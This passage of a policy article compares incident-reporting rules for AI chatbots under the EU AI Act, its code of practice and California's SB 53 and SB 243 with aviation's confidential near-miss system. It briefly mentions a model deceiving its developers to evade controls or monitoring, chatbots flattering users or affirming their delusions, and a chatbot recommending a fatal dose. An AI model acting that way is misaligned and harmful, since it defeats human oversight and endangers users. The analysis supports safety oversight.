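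Californians no longer have the old measure, which was poor, and the department doesn't appear to have published any of the new data that replaces it. Companies may mark confidential business information in their submissions if they justify each redaction, and the redacted version may be open to public-records requests.

UN guidelines that preceded the June 2026 regulation on automated driving defined a critical occurrence as a collision that caused an injury needing medical attention, damage above a threshold or an airbag deployment. They treated an emergency manoeuvre that prevented a collision as non-critical but still relevant to safety. The guidelines weren't binding, so companies' duties depend on how the regulation defines critical and significant occurrences.

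### Chatbot rules mostly start from harm

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A breach of rights is a wrong that has already happened, even if it injures no one, so it is not a near miss. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine but the user checks with a pharmacist before taking it, there is no serious incident.

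The Act imposes reporting duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and separately on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 sets out how these developers can meet their duty. Under the code, they should report a death within 10 days, and serious harm to health within 15 days, if they know or reasonably suspect that their model contributed.

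The code also says developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A theft could be reportable before anyone has misused the model. The code gives near misses as a reason for a company to reassess its own safety framework, but doesn't list them among the incidents to report.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Three of the four types of incident require harm. Theft or alteration of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The third type is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause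 over $1 billion in damage.

The remaining type is closer to a near miss, because nobody needs to have been hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the catastrophic-risk requirement excludes nearly all the dangers discussed so far, such as a chatbot confirming one user's belief that their family is spying on them.

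SB 243, another California law from 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The count includes every referral, whether or not the user later came to harm.

| Rule | What companies report | Whether it can include an event without harm |
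|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Not near misses, though a breach of rights needn't cause injury |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents and cybersecurity breaches | Yes, for a security breach |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Yes, for some deception by a model |
| SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | Yes, but only as part of a total |

A referral count is hard to interpret. A company whose software misses most users in danger will have a low count, while a more careful company might have a high one. The law as passed doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they had, so readers can't turn the count into a rate. They also wouldn't know how many people were referred. If every message directing a user to seek help counted as a referral, Adam Raine alone would have added more than 100 to the total, according to OpenAI's figures.

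The count of referrals also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot should have referred someone to a crisis service and didn't, which are the ones that most resemble near misses. A company could estimate their number by having people review a random sample of conversations about suicide. SB 243 requires companies to report the number of referrals instead, probably because software can count them automatically.

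None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account when it banned her in June 2025, so only OpenAI's own threshold for calling the police applied. No one had yet been harmed, the messages didn't meet SB 53's definition, and SB 243 concerns suicide, not violence against others.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has collected near-miss reports from the people involved for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

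The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by asking pilots to report such events. Few wanted to send evidence of their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports.

ASRS gives people several reasons to report. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database. The FAA can't use the reports to punish the people who submit them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. NASA sends out alerts about hazards and publishes lessons from the reports, so pilots can see that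 reporting is worthwhile.

The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years can't use it to avoid a penalty. These exceptions stop pilots from using the system to excuse recklessness.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are voluntary, so NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens. Reports of runway confusion could double because confusion doubled, or because a safety campaign persuaded more pilots to report it. The system is better at explaining how things go wrong, because pilots can describe what they misunderstood and why, which no sensor records.

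### What would carry over to AI

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase drew on reporting systems in aviation and other fields to propose one for AI that would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reports. The combination makes sense because no single group sees every failure. But a confidential system for chatbots would have to work differently from the one for pilots.

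Pilots usually know when a flight nearly ended badly, but a chatbot user who accepts a wrong dose or a flattering delusion may never find out. A public reporting form would therefore miss many of the same problems as a thumbs-down button. Employees would probably be the most useful reporters. OpenAI's testers thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off, and some of its staff reportedly wanted to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge account. Both groups could have reported these concerns to an outside body before anyone knew how events would turn out.

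These employees would need protection from their employer more than from a regulator, because a tester who reports a bad release hasn't broken a law but may have signed a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, mainly those linked to catastrophic risk. A wider system would also need to cover concerns about harm to ordinary users.

Anonymity would also be harder to guarantee than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so removing a few details can hide who wrote a report. But only a few companies make the leading chatbots, and a description of an unusual feature could identify the company and the small team that built it. A conversation can also identify the user, even without a name. The body running the system might have to publish general lessons and withhold the underlying reports, which would make its conclusions harder to check.

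Companies would also have reason to hesitate because their reports could be used against them in court. Reporting to ASRS can spare a pilot a penalty, but it doesn't protect an airline from a lawsuit over a crash. Chatbot companies are already being sued over deaths, and a report of an earlier close call could help show that a company knew of the danger. Keeping such reports out of court would encourage candour, but it could deprive bereaved families of evidence. One compromise would be to protect the report but leave the original logs and internal messages available to the courts.

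Even a well-run confidential system wouldn't show how common each failure is. To address this, airlines also analyse recorded flight data for signs of trouble, such as a plane approaching the runway too fast. A separate FAA programme protects what they share. Chatbot companies could similarly label a random sample of conversations and report the results with the total number of conversations and the classifier's measured error rates. Employees' reports could then suggest new failures to look for in the sample, including ones no classifier had been built to find.
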